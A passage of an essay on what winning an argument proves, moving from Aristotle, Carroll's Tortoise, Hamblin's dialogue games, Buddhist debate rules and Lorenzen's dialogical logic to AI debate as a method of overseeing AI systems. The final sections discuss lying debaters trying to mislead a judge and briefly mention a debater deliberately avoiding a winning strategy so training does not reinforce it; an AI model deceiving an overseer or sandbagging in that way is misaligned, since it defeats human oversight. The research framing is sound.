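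Clarke (2024), in *Who Needs a Proof of the Principle of Non-Contradiction?*, argues that Aristotle aims to meet his opponents' demand for a demonstration of the principle and win their assent to it, which is a separate task from making them abandon their claim that contradictions can be true. He can't give them a demonstration in the strict sense, but he can argue from premises they accept to show why they must accept the principle too.

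Clarke's reading explains well why Aristotle spends so long on what can and cannot be demonstrated. But it makes the opponent's assent less significant than one might expect, since an opponent who assents to a claim may also assent to its denial. *Laws of Non-Contradiction, Laws of the Excluded Middle and Logics* (2004) points out that some systems of logic tolerate contradictions and still prove the formula "not both A and not-A". Getting a dialetheist to accept the formula would therefore settle little. Berto (2008) looks for a different formulation of the law of non-contradiction that even a dialetheist could not dispute.

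Another objection is that the proof begs the question in its use of the word "not". Simionato attributes it to Filippo Costantini, who draws on the dialetheist Graham Priest. In classical logic, to deny something is always and only to exclude it. On Priest's account, in some peculiar cases a denial excludes a statement and the statement still holds. Anyone who reads "not" in Priest's way can reject step 5 of the proof, which moves from "must be" to "cannot fail to be".

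Simionato answers that the truth of a premise may require the truth of the conclusion even though no one's belief in the premise is based on belief in the conclusion. For example, I may be sure that I mean something by "man" without first having thought about the principle of non-contradiction. Lear makes the related point that the principle is not one of the premises. People who accept that a thing is a man already treat that as ruling out its not being one, and the principle describes what they do. These replies show that Aristotle does not argue in a circle, but they do not require Priest to give up his reading of "not".

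Aristotle also seems to rely on his theory of essences. On that theory, a man is a man by nature and would cease to exist if he stopped being one, but he can turn pale and survive. The "must" in step 4 depends on this theory. Aristotle accuses his opponents of doing away with essences, but that charge will not trouble someone who never believed in them. It is also unclear how the proof would work for a word like "white", which does not name the nature of anything.

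Lear thinks that part of the argument survives without the theory. To assert anything is to exclude some possibility, so a person who says that the table is white, and then that it is not, cancels the first assertion instead of adding a second. This argument needs no view about the nature of tables. But it is about assertion, and Aristotle wanted a principle about tables, men and everything else.

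### Having to believe it and its being true

Philosophers often compare Aristotle's proof to a transcendental argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* sets out the usual pattern. The argument starts from something a sceptic accepts, claims that it would be impossible without something he doubts, and concludes that the thing he doubts must be the case. Kant, for example, starts from our awareness that our thoughts and sensations follow one another in time. He argues that we could not have this awareness unless we perceived lasting things outside us in space. Aristotle starts from the fact that his opponent says something meaningful.

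In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud made an objection that applies to all such arguments. According to Stern's *Transcendental Arguments* (2007), Stroud thought the sceptic could always plausibly reply that we need only believe the thing in question, or that it need only look true. Schüz, in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, calls this the substitution objection, because wherever the argument has "p" as a necessary condition, the sceptic substitutes "the belief that p". Stroud later said he could see how one way of thinking might require another, but asked how anyone could cross the "bridge of necessity" needed to get from our thinking to facts about the world.

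The objection to Aristotle is that conversation requires only that speakers treat "man" as excluding "not man", which they could do even if some things in the world were both. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant to show that the principle of non-contradiction is true or only that no one can disbelieve it. In his own summary, he calls it the most indisputable of all beliefs.

The ancient philosopher Protagoras held that things are as they appear to each person, so on his view, showing how things must appear to him also shows how they are. If nothing can appear to him to be both so and not so, then by his own doctrine nothing is both so and not so. But this argument depends on his doctrine, so people who reject the doctrine learn nothing about the world from the argument.

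Stern doubts that Stroud has found the real weakness in transcendental arguments. A claim that one way of thinking requires another is also a claim about what is necessary, and Stroud does not explain why we should be better at judging claims of that kind. Stern's own objection is that sceptics about the external world distrust the senses because the senses sometimes mislead us. Our judgements about what is necessary sometimes mislead us too, so these sceptics have the same reason to reject the key premise of a transcendental argument.

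Non-contradiction is a special case because Stroud's objection itself seems to rely on it. Applied here, the objection is that the principle might be false even though everyone must believe it, and "false" in that claim is supposed to exclude "true". This does not let Aristotle conclude that the principle is true, since it shows only that the objector cannot do without it either. But it does mean that nobody can give a reasoned case for rejecting the principle wholesale without using it. That puts the principle in a strong position, but it is not a proof from independently established premises.

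### The Tortoise and the notebook

A person can respect the principle of non-contradiction and still refuse to draw a conclusion. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote the Alice books, described such a refusal in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895. It drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017) in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, but it has since become a classic in the philosophy of logic. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down three statements adapted from Euclid:

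- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet the statement "If A and B are true, Z must be true", which he calls C, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z. The Tortoise grants C at Achilles' request, and Achilles writes it in his notebook and says the Tortoise must now accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this depends on another statement, D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." He grants D as well, which leads to E. Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

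Achilles cannot make the Tortoise accept Z by adding premises, because however many premises the Tortoise grants, he still has to infer Z from them. At each stage, Achilles adds a statement that anyone who grants the premises so far must accept Z. That statement becomes a new premise, but it is only about the earlier ones. The Tortoise can therefore ask for another statement about the longer list, and so on without end.

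Adding a premise helps when an argument lacks one. "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" lacks the premise "All men are mortal." The argument from A and B to Z lacks no premise, because if A and B are true then Z is true, whether or not anyone writes C down.

Achilles makes his mistake before he adds any premise. The Tortoise asks whether a reader who accepts A and B, but not C, is as yet under no logical necessity to accept Z, and Achilles wrongly answers, "Quite so." Z follows from A and B, so that reader is already mistaken in not accepting it, whatever he thinks of C. Achilles has confused what follows from the Tortoise's admissions with what he can get the Tortoise to admit. Later he says that Logic would take the Tortoise "by the throat", but a valid argument cannot make anyone accept anything. Lear advises Achilles to reply that the inference is valid as it stands and needs no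 further premise.

Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, holds that arguments by their nature involve presuppositions. On such a view, a person who offers an argument assumes that the premises support the conclusion rather than stating this as another premise. Carroll's Tortoise accepts every logical principle Achilles states but does not reason with any of them. Besson (2023), in *Norms, reasons and reasoning*, examines how the regress bears on the connection between knowing a logical principle and reasoning with it.

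Lewis Carroll's Tortoise is in one way a harder case than Aristotle's opponent. He says only that he does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, and never that it is false. His commitments to A, B, C, D and so on are consistent, so Achilles has no contradiction to expose.

### What a listener can conclude

Lear thinks Aristotle was never trying to persuade the man who denies the principle of non-contradiction: "the argument is for our sake, not for his". It is for readers, and for students at the back of Plato's Academy who may have found Heraclitus attractive. They can see that the opponent relies on the principle, even if he never admits it, because he uses words with definite meanings and avoids walking into wells.

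When an ordinary speaker says that a statement is false, a listener who trusts him has some reason to doubt it. The same denial tells the listener little when it comes from a man who thinks that every statement is both true and false, because he would have said the same about any statement. Aristotle complains that discussion with such a man is about nothing, since he says neither "yes" nor "no" but "yes and no". A dialetheist calls very few statements both true and false and gives reasons for each, so a listener still has to consider the liar paradox on its merits.

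With the Tortoise, what the listener can conclude depends on what he knows about A and B. If he has good reason to believe both, and sees that Z follows, he has good reason to believe Z, whether or not the Tortoise agrees. If he knows only that the two speakers accept A and B, he has learned only what follows from their shared opinions. Either way, he has to see for himself that Z follows, because the entries in the notebook can't replace that step for him or for the Tortoise.

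A refusal to draw a conclusion may be justified. A listener can test it by asking for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. If someone argues that all swans are white because every swan anyone has seen is white, an objector can describe a black swan that nobody has seen yet. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise would have to describe two lines that are each as long as a third but differ in length from each other. He never tries, so his refusal is unsupported. That does not prove the inference valid, since a better objector might find a counterexample.

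The Tortoise also draws a conclusion of his own. He says that he needn't grant Z until he has granted E, and then adds, "So it's quite a necessary step, you see?" He expects Achilles to accept this inference even though nobody has written down a premise that licenses it. Achilles says that he sees, but he could have asked the Tortoise to write that premise in the notebook first.

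## When winning an argument amounts to a proof

A refutation depends on what the opponent happened to grant, which is why Vlastos asked what entitled Socrates to treat his refutations as proofs. Philosophers and logicians have tried several ways to make winning an argument count as a proof. Some forbid debaters to retract what they have admitted. Some allow only premises that both sides accept. Others require that a debater be able to win against every possible opponent.

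### Holding speakers to their words

In 1970 Charles Hamblin described debating games in which each player has a commitment store, a list of the statements the player has made or accepted. *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues* (Woods and Walton, 1978) sets out the rules of one such game. A statement goes into the speaker's store, and also into the hearer's unless the hearer immediately rejects it, declines to commit to it or asks why. A player who hears "Why S?" must deny S, withdraw it or support it. The usual way to support S is to state some T together with "if T, then S", and T can be any statement. Saying "no commitment S" removes S from the player's store. If a player's store contains both S and its negation, the other player can say "resolve S", and the first player must then withdraw one of the two.

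Hamblin did not intend the commitment stores as records of belief, so the game also suits a debater arguing an assigned side. He also did not require them to be consistent, because players would then have to detect even very remote consequences of what they had said. Both stores contain the axioms of the game's logic from the start, and no one can withdraw or question them, so an opponent who denies those axioms cannot play. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise still could, because accepting S and "if S, then T" does not commit a player to T.

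Suppose Bob's store contains the claims that there are 11 primes up to 30, 6 up to 15, and 3 from 16 to 30. Alice gets him to state that the total is therefore not 11, and when she tells him to resolve the conflict, he withdraws the new statement and keeps the rest. Hamblin's basic rules allow this because they don't specify what should happen when a player rejects a consequence of his other commitments. If Alice insists on a stricter version, Bob can withdraw the 3 as well and make no commitment about the upper half. When she asks why he says 11, he can offer a reason, drop it once she attacks it, and offer another. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that players of Hamblin's game can keep retracting forever. Alice may therefore refute every reason Bob gives for his total without refuting the total itself.

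Forbidding retraction, the obvious remedy, does not guarantee that a debater's answers are true. Hamblin also formalised the Obligation Game, which does not allow retraction and is based on a medieval exercise. In the medieval version, the respondent usually began by accepting a false statement and then had to answer questions without contradicting himself. A skilful respondent could stay consistent throughout and still end up having accepted many false statements.

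Krabbe argues that a reasonable discussion needs some retraction. It begins with one person asserting a thesis and another doubting it, and it succeeds when one of them gives way. A person who never gives way, even to a compelling argument, is a poor discussant. But an opponent who grants a premise and then questions it again as soon as someone draws a conclusion from it can wreck any discussion. The problem is how to allow the useful retractions and prevent, or at least penalize, the others.

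*Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) sets different rules for withdrawing different kinds of commitment. A speaker has the burden of proof for what he asserts, but not for what he merely concedes, since a concession only lets the other side use the statement. If he withdraws the thesis he set out to defend, he loses, at least on that point. He may withdraw a reason, but he must then also withdraw other reasons that depend on it. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the good skating weather will last because John says the almanac predicts it. When Olga questions the almanac's reliability, Peter switches to the weather reports. By dropping the almanac he also drops his reliance on John, because each was useless without the other. He keeps his thesis but now has to defend it on new grounds.

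Walton and Krabbe also recognise "dark-side" commitments, which a speaker has never stated in the discussion but which his background or behaviour suggests. One possible rule is that once questioning has revealed such a commitment, the speaker can't withdraw it for the rest of that discussion. Vlastos thought Socrates could find in anyone a stock of beliefs that the person can't abandon to save a thesis, and this rule would give a questioner such a stock by stipulation. Walton and Krabbe's full model puts strict exchanges, in which players must stand by what they say, inside a looser discussion in which they may change their minds. Speakers can confuse the two, and *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton 1993) explains several traditional fallacies as shifts from one type of dialogue to another.

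Retraction rules can stop Bob from escaping a refutation by taking back what he admitted, but they don't make its premises more credible. If he has to stand by the 6 and the 3, Alice can make him give up 11. But the same rule would then make him accept 9, because it holds him to a false admission as firmly as to a true one.

### Premises that both sides accept

Hamblin also considered a rule that a player who answers "Why S?" may cite only statements both players are already committed to. He wanted it to prevent circular arguments, but Woods and Walton found that it doesn't always.

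Their counterexample uses primes. Suppose two players agree, wrongly, that there are 11 primes up to 30, and so agree that there are 6 in the lower half if and only if there are 5 in the upper half. The questioner accepts that there are 5 in the upper half and asks why she should accept that there are 6 in the lower half. The answerer cites the 5, and she accepts the 6. She then withdraws the 5 and asks for a reason to accept it. He cites the 6, which they both now accept, and she accepts the 5 again. Both players accepted each reason when he gave it, but each figure's only support is the other, and one of them is false.

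Buddhist philosophers in India had argued about a similar rule more than a thousand years earlier. In *Reasoning-for-others in Candrakīrti’s Madhyamaka thought*, Yoshimizu (2013) traces the rule to Dignāga, a Buddhist logician of the fifth and sixth centuries. Dignāga held that a proof meant for someone else needs a thesis, a reason and an example, and that both parties must accept the reason and the subject of the thesis. If only one party accepts the reason, it needs its own proof. He also expected a debater to teach others the same reasoning that had led him to understand the matter, so that they would share his certainty.

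This was a problem for the Madhyamaka school. Its founder, Nāgārjuna, taught in the second century that nothing exists in its own right. He opened his main work by denying that anything arises from itself, from something else, from both or from no cause. His opponents thought the things under discussion were fully real and his followers did not, so it was unclear whether the two sides had a subject in common.

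The rival Sāṃkhya school held that things arise from themselves. Around the year 500, the Madhyamaka commentator Buddhapālita replied that it would be pointless for something that already exists to arise, and that if it did, it would arise endlessly. He only drew out what followed from the Sāṃkhya view, without offering a formal proof of his own.

Bhāviveka, writing in the sixth century, argued that a bare thesis cannot establish its own truth, and that Buddhapālita's argument was open to objection because it lacked a proper reason and example. He wanted a proof that met Dignāga's standard, with premises that both parties accept, so he separated ordinary usage from ultimate truth. In ordinary usage, both sides can talk about things and agree that they exist, and he took their existence as his reason for concluding that they do not arise from themselves. He left out of the debate the doctrine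 that things are ultimately unreal. At the end of his commentary, he denied that the reasons, examples and inferences he had used had any ultimate standing.

In the seventh century Candrakīrti defended Buddhapālita. He argued that a Madhyamaka philosopher can't accept what the opponents call "things", even in ordinary usage, because the opponents build into the word a kind of reality that he rejects. Bhāviveka therefore had to either abandon the school's teaching or argue about a subject he didn't accept, which would break the rule he claimed to follow. Candrakīrti also thought that the burden of proof lay with the Sāṃkhya philosophers, because they had asserted that things arise from themselves.

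Candrakīrti concluded that an argument from premises that only the opponent accepts is enough. In one such argument, he said that a clay pot standing in front of us doesn't need to come into being again. If a Sāṃkhya philosopher thinks that the pot already exists in the lump of clay, he should say that it doesn't need to come into being from the clay either. Candrakīrti compared this to a lawsuit, in which a man can lose on the word of a witness whom both parties accept, or on his own word, but not on the other party's word.

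Dignāga had already classed arguments like Buddhapālita's as refutations rather than proofs. His example is a dispute over the claim that sound is permanent because it has no form. An opponent can object that actions have no form either, so they would also be permanent, which the claimant denies. The opponent can also object that if sound were permanent, we would hear it all the time. The first objection only shows that the claimant's views conflict. The second is closer to a proof, because anyone can notice that a sound has stopped.

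Candrakīrti's position is coherent because he claims to have no thesis of his own. When he denies that things arise from themselves, he is not implying that they arise in some other way. He wants to rid the opponent of a mistaken view, and a refutation can do that. But someone who wants to know how pots come into being learns from the refutation only that the Sāṃkhya account conflicts with something else its defenders believe. His lawsuit analogy has the same limit, since a defendant can also lose by confessing falsely.

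Bhāviveka's rule is more useful to a listener, who has reason to accept the conclusion if they also have reason to believe the shared premises. But the two parties can share a mistake, as the players who agreed on 11 primes did. The rule also lets a stubborn opponent block any proof by refusing a premise, however well established, because the premise is then no longer common ground.

Later Madhyamaka philosophers in India mostly sided with Bhāviveka. In the eighth century Jñānagarbha and Kamalaśīla argued that the same things need only appear to both sides, whatever each side believes about the ultimate nature of those things. Yoshimizu judges that Candrakīrti's attempt to abolish the rule failed in India, although Tibetan scholars later revived his ideas. But Dharmakīrti, the most influential logician after Dignāga, did consider arguments from an opponent's own views legitimate, as Hugon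 reports in *Universals, Demons’ Pots, and Demons’ Permanent Pots*. His successors linked such arguments to proofs by reversing them. Buddhapālita argued that if the pot already existed, it would not need to come into being. The reversed argument is that the pot does need to come into being, so it did not already exist. This is a proof if its premise about the pot is true, and support for that premise has to come from watching potters, not from the Sāṃkhya philosopher's agreement.

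### Beating every possible opponent

In 1958 the German logician Paul Lorenzen proposed treating logic itself as a debate, and he developed the idea with Kuno Lorenz. One player, the proponent, defends a thesis, and the other, the opponent, attacks it. Let Alice be the proponent and Bob the opponent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives rules for attacking and answering each kind of statement:

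| Statement | Attack | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Ask for one half, chosen by the attacker | Assert that half |
| X or Y | Ask which | Assert either half, chosen by the speaker |
| If X, then Y | Assert X | Assert Y |
| Not X | Assert X | None |

These rules apply to both players, but some others do not. Alice may assert an elementary statement, one with no logical words such as "and" or "not", only after Bob has asserted it. Bob may attack each of her statements only once, while she may attack his repeatedly. Each player may answer only the latest open attack, and only once. A player with no move left loses.

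Let A be "There are 6 primes up to 15" and B be "There are 4 primes from 16 to 30". Alice defends the thesis "If A and B, then B and A":

1. Alice asserts the thesis.
2. Bob attacks it by asserting "A and B".
3. Alice answers "B and A".
4. Bob asks for one half of this, say B.
5. Alice may not assert B yet, so she attacks Bob's "A and B" by asking for its second half.
6. Bob answers "B".
7. Alice asserts B. Bob has no move left and loses.

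Bob's only real choice is at step 4. If he asks for A there, Alice asks for the first half of "A and B" and wins in the same way. Withdrawing an admission would not help him, because he asserted "A and B" to attack her thesis and would have no attack without it. At step 6, naming B is his only legal move.

Now suppose Alice defends "If A, then B". Bob attacks by asserting A. She has to answer with B, but she can't, because Bob hasn't asserted it. She can't attack his A either, because no one can attack an elementary statement. She loses, even though A and B are both true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) describes a version in which the opponent may make concessions before play begins. If Bob concedes B, or something that lets Alice force him to assert it, she wins. But then she has shown only that her thesis follows from what he conceded.

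A single win proves little even without concessions. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of the thesis "A, and if A then A". If Bob asks for the second half, he must attack it by asserting A, and Alice wins by repeating his A. If he asks for the first half, she has no reply and loses, so she wins only if Bob chooses badly. Alice can also lose with a logically true thesis by choosing the wrong half of an "or" statement to defend.

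To prove her thesis, Alice needs a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever moves Bob makes. Irving and colleagues also analyse AI debate by asking who wins when both sides play as well as possible. Under the rules above, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when her thesis is provable in intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "X or Y" must prove X or prove Y. Walter Felscher proved this in 1985 by giving procedures that turn any winning strategy into an ordinary written proof and vice versa. *Dialogues for proof search* (2014) announced Kuno, a program that uses these games to prove theorems of intuitionistic logic.

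Some theses give Bob infinitely many possible moves. If Alice says that every number has a certain property, he attacks by naming a number, and she must have a reply whichever one he names. She can cover them all by preparing one reply that assumes nothing about which number he named. No general method can decide, for every thesis containing "every" and "some", whether she has a winning strategy.

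Relaxing the rules for Alice gives classical logic, the kind in most textbooks. She may then answer an earlier attack that is still open, and may answer the same attack more than once. The thesis "A or not A" shows the difference. Bob asks which, and Alice must say "not A", because she cannot assert A until he does. He attacks by asserting A, which she has no way to answer, so she loses under the intuitionistic rules. The classical rules let her return to his first question and answer "A", now that he has asserted it. Under these rules, she has a winning strategy exactly when her thesis is valid in classical logic.

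What a win proves therefore depends on the rules, and playing the game cannot justify them. *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* (2013) notes that some of the rules appear arbitrary. Someone who rejects "A or not A" will not change his mind after losing the classical game, because he will object to Alice's second answer.

The principle of non-contradiction has a similar status. Alice can always win with "Not both A and not A". Bob has to attack it by asserting "A and not A", as Aristotle's opponent would. Alice asks him for each half in turn, then attacks his "not A" by asserting A. Bob loses because the table allows no answer to an attack on "not". A dialetheist such as Priest could refuse to play by that rule, so the win does not prove the principle to someone who doubts it.

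Among players who accept the rules, a winning strategy proves the thesis, which Socrates's refutations could not do. Alice introduces no elementary statement of her own and uses only those Bob makes when he attacks her. The Stanford encyclopedia connects this restriction with an idea in Plato's *Gorgias*, that the best ground for a claim in an argument is that the opponent has already conceded it or that it follows from his concessions. In a single conversation such a concession may be a mistake, but that doesn't matter here because Alice's thesis holds whether A and B are true or false.

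For the same reason, her strategy can't establish how many primes there are up to 30. She could defend the thesis "If A and B, and if A and B together imply that there are 10 primes up to 30, then there are 10" against every opponent, but she would also win if she replaced the 4 in B with 3 and the 10 with 9. Both theses are logically true, and neither gives the count. To conclude that there are 10, she needs to establish A, B and the arithmetic that connects them to the total.

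Critics have long complained that the standard game is too formal because neither player can ask the other to justify an elementary statement. In some newer versions, the opponent can challenge such a statement, and the proponent must then give her grounds for it. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka designed games that settle elementary statements by whether they are true, regardless of who has conceded them. In such a game, Bob could not save his count of the upper half by denying that 29 is prime, but someone would have to supply the fact that it is prime.

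## How a debate reduces a denied claim to one the judge can check

In AI debate, the judge has no reason to take either debater's word that 29 is prime. The judge has to check, and may be able to test one number but not a long list. Irving and colleagues therefore use the debate to narrow the question. When one debater denies a premise, that premise becomes the next question. The debaters argue about a part of it, then about a part of that part, until they disagree about something the judge can check without their help.

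### The eleventh prime

Take Bob's consistent answer of 11 primes up to 30, made up of 6 up to 15 and 5 from 16 to 30. Alice, who says 10, accepts the 6 and denies the 5, so they split 16–30 in two and each give a count for both parts. They go on splitting whichever part they disagree about:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Bob's count | Other part, with the agreed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 10 | 11 | |
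| 16–30 | 4 | 5 | 1–15: 6 |
| 23–30 | 2 | 3 | 16–22: 2 |
| 27–30 | 1 | 2 | 23–26: 1 |
| 27–28 | 0 | 1 | 29–30: 1 |
| 27 | 0 | 1 | 28: 0 |

Bob now has to maintain that 27 is prime. The judge sees that 27 is 3 times 9 and rules for Alice.

Bob never concedes anything. He denies Alice's count at every stage, and he can go on to deny that 27 is 3 times 9. His counts are consistent, since each pair adds up to the count before it, but he loses because his total is one too high. If the counts for two parts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong, so Alice always has a false count to challenge. Bob could have counted 21 or 25 as the extra prime instead of 27, but he couldn't reach his total without wrongly counting some number as prime.

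In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, only the debater defending a total gives counts, and the opponent says which count is wrong. Bob could therefore attack Alice's 10 instead of defending his 11, but he would do no better. All her counts are true, so whichever one he disputes, he ends up denying a true statement about a single number.

By testing one number and doing a few additions, the judge has shown that Bob's counts are not all correct. But the total is 10 only if the agreed counts are correct too, and the judge has not checked those. The reason to believe them is that neither debater disputed them, even though a debater who knew that one was wrong could have won by giving a different total. This is a good reason only if the debaters play well. If Alice had said 9 and Bob 11, one of them could have won with a false answer.

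The method saves little work on thirty numbers, but each doubling of the range adds only one more split. For the primes up to a trillion, about forty splits narrow the range to a single number.

### Following one branch

The same thing can happen in an argument without numbers. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. They discuss only the point that currently decides the matter, leaving out Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers and Hawaii. The debate ends when a debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It should not end just because the judge feels sure, since the judge may have felt sure of Bali before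 hearing about the passport.

A complete case for Alaska would be an enormous tree of points, objections and replies, and the debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score at the end. If two strong players finish the game, the score is evidence about the move. If the players are weak, it is much poorer evidence, because the loser might have misplayed a winning position.

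### A move for every reply

To say exactly what such debates can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a simple procedure, H. It reads the question q and whatever the debaters have said, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The answer to q is "yes" under the following conditions:

- With no debaters, H(q) = 1.
- With one adviser, there is a statement x such that H(q, x) = 1.
- With two debaters who speak once each, there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.
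- In a longer debate, there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that, for every further reply, and so on, H outputs 1.

An adviser is useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, an adviser can show that a large number is not prime by naming a divisor other than 1 and itself. In a debate where Alice argues for yes and Bob argues for no, the statement beginning "there is a move such that for every reply" is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy. "Every reply" includes every possible denial, so Bob cannot change the answer by refusing to concede.

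Irving and colleagues prove that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps can solve any problem in the class PSPACE, given a suitable polynomial-time judge for that problem. "Polynomial" means that the number of steps is limited by some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

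A computer with only 100 bits of memory can pass through more than 10<sup>30</sup> different states before it has to repeat one. The debaters can handle such a long run by splitting time the way they split the range of numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a program ends by printing "yes". She writes down the contents of memory halfway through the run, and Bob says which half contains an error. She then writes down the contents at the midpoint of that half. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks whether one state of the memory leads to the next. Each state has to be short enough to write down, which is why the theorem limits memory but not time.

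Debates of this length can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate, keeping only one in memory at a time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems a polynomial-time judge can solve alone or with one adviser. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in any game with a polynomial limit on its length, such as Go with a limited number of turns. Li and colleagues trace the idea to Chandra and others' 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers that can alternate between checking whether some choice succeeds and whether every choice does.

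Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect any practical AI system to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a mistake. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. They construct problems that two opposed debaters cannot learn to answer, but that two cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater might avoid trying a successful strategy so that training does not reinforce it.

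Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI's main advantage over people will be in computation. On standard assumptions about physics, no machine is likely to solve the hardest cases of these problems. An AI system is more likely to surpass people by having learned facts about the world that they have not. If so, the theorem addresses the wrong kind of advantage, and it matters more whether a debater can show the judge why those facts are true.

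### How little the judge has to read

A debate that is short enough in theory could still take too much of a person's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, across the question and the debaters' statements, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The judge can choose each bit based on those already read.

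Suppose a circuit of a million logic gates computes the answer, each gate combining two bits into one. Alice writes out the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one of those outputs doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob names that gate. The judge needs 20 bits for the gate's number, one for its output and two for its inputs, or 23 in total. In general, the judge needs at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, rounded up, plus three.

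Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply this method to the judge's own work. The judge in the PSPACE theorem may have to do a long calculation after the debate. Alice can write out that calculation, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. So for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Conversely, any problem that a debate can settle with the judge reading so few bits is in PSPACE, if the definition of PSPACE allows some extra information that depends only on the question's length.

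The judge can't do much better than this. If the judge reads 20 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, those choices can lead to only about a million different bits. So if each of a question's million bits could affect the answer, the judge has to read about 20. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question a million bits long requires only around 20 reads by the judge, however hard the problem. That figure is close to the minimum, and some problems may need more. If checking the debate takes a circuit of a trillion gates, their method uses about 43 reads. The judge still reads very little, but Alice has to write out a trillion values and Bob has to find a wrong one. The result assumes that both can do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters'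 computing power is limited, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

Reading a bit is also much easier than judging whether a study supports a claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* counts human judgements instead of bits, and limits the debaters to polynomial time. Under certain assumptions, a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation that relies on human judgement by consulting that judgement a fixed number of times.

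### Why the denier need not agree

A judge can therefore reach a sound verdict against someone who never admits anything, provided that four premises hold:

1. The judge is right about final claims, the small claims at which debates stop.
2. Claims keep one meaning throughout the debate, and the subclaims settle the larger claim.
3. When a claim is false, the honest debater can find a false subclaim.
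4. The debate reaches a claim that the judge can check.

Suppose Bob defends a false claim with subclaims that would establish it if they were all true. At least one of them must then be false. Alice finds a false one, and the debate moves to it. Bob has to defend it with further subclaims, and at least one of those is false for the same reason. Eventually they reach a false claim that the judge can check, and Bob loses.

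Now suppose Alice defends a true claim with true subclaims. Whichever one Bob denies, she can defend it with further true subclaims, until they reach one the judge can check. The judge finds it true and rules for Alice. The protocol is called sound because a defender of a false claim can be made to lose, and complete because an honest defender of a true claim can always win.

This argument doesn't depend on what Bob believes or admits. He does have to state his subclaims, since Alice can't look for the false one otherwise, and a judge should count a refusal as a failure to defend the claim. But he can defend a side he doesn't believe in, because Alice, unlike Vlastos's Socrates, needs only a definite statement to attack. The judge also takes over drawing the inferences, so if Bob denies that 6 and 4 make 10, the judge can add them.

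How well the subclaims settle the larger claim depends on how the debaters combine them. Li and colleagues require a rule that answers the larger question correctly whenever the answers to the smaller ones are correct. The simplest rule is that a claim is true if all its subclaims are. Irving and colleagues suggest that, when many considerations bear on a question, one debater could summarise them and the other could attack any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they are not sure it works in general.

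The argument can fail if the judge shares the liar's false belief, a word changes meaning during the debate, or neither debater can find the flaw in a very large argument. It can fail even without these problems if the debate never reaches anything the judge can check.

### Evidence that a debater can't fake

Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that the judge never sees. Alice says it landed heads and Bob says tails. Alice can add details, such as where the coin fell and who was watching, but Bob can make up details too. A liar could say anything an honest debater could, so the judge would hear the same words however the coin landed and would have to give the same verdict. Splitting the claim into smaller ones doesn't help, because the judge can't check those either.

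In the primes example, the judge could work out whether 27 was prime from the question alone. Most questions can't be settled by calculation, so the judge needs some evidence the debaters did not invent.

Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image-recognition program that never saw the whole picture. It was trained to guess the digit from a few inked pixels chosen at random, and was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, one player named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. The judge then decided which digit fitted better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures with six pixels and on 85.2% with four.

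The judge's task was easier because it chose between two digits instead of ten, but the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each picture and succeeded if any of them fooled the judge. The honest player did much better when the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

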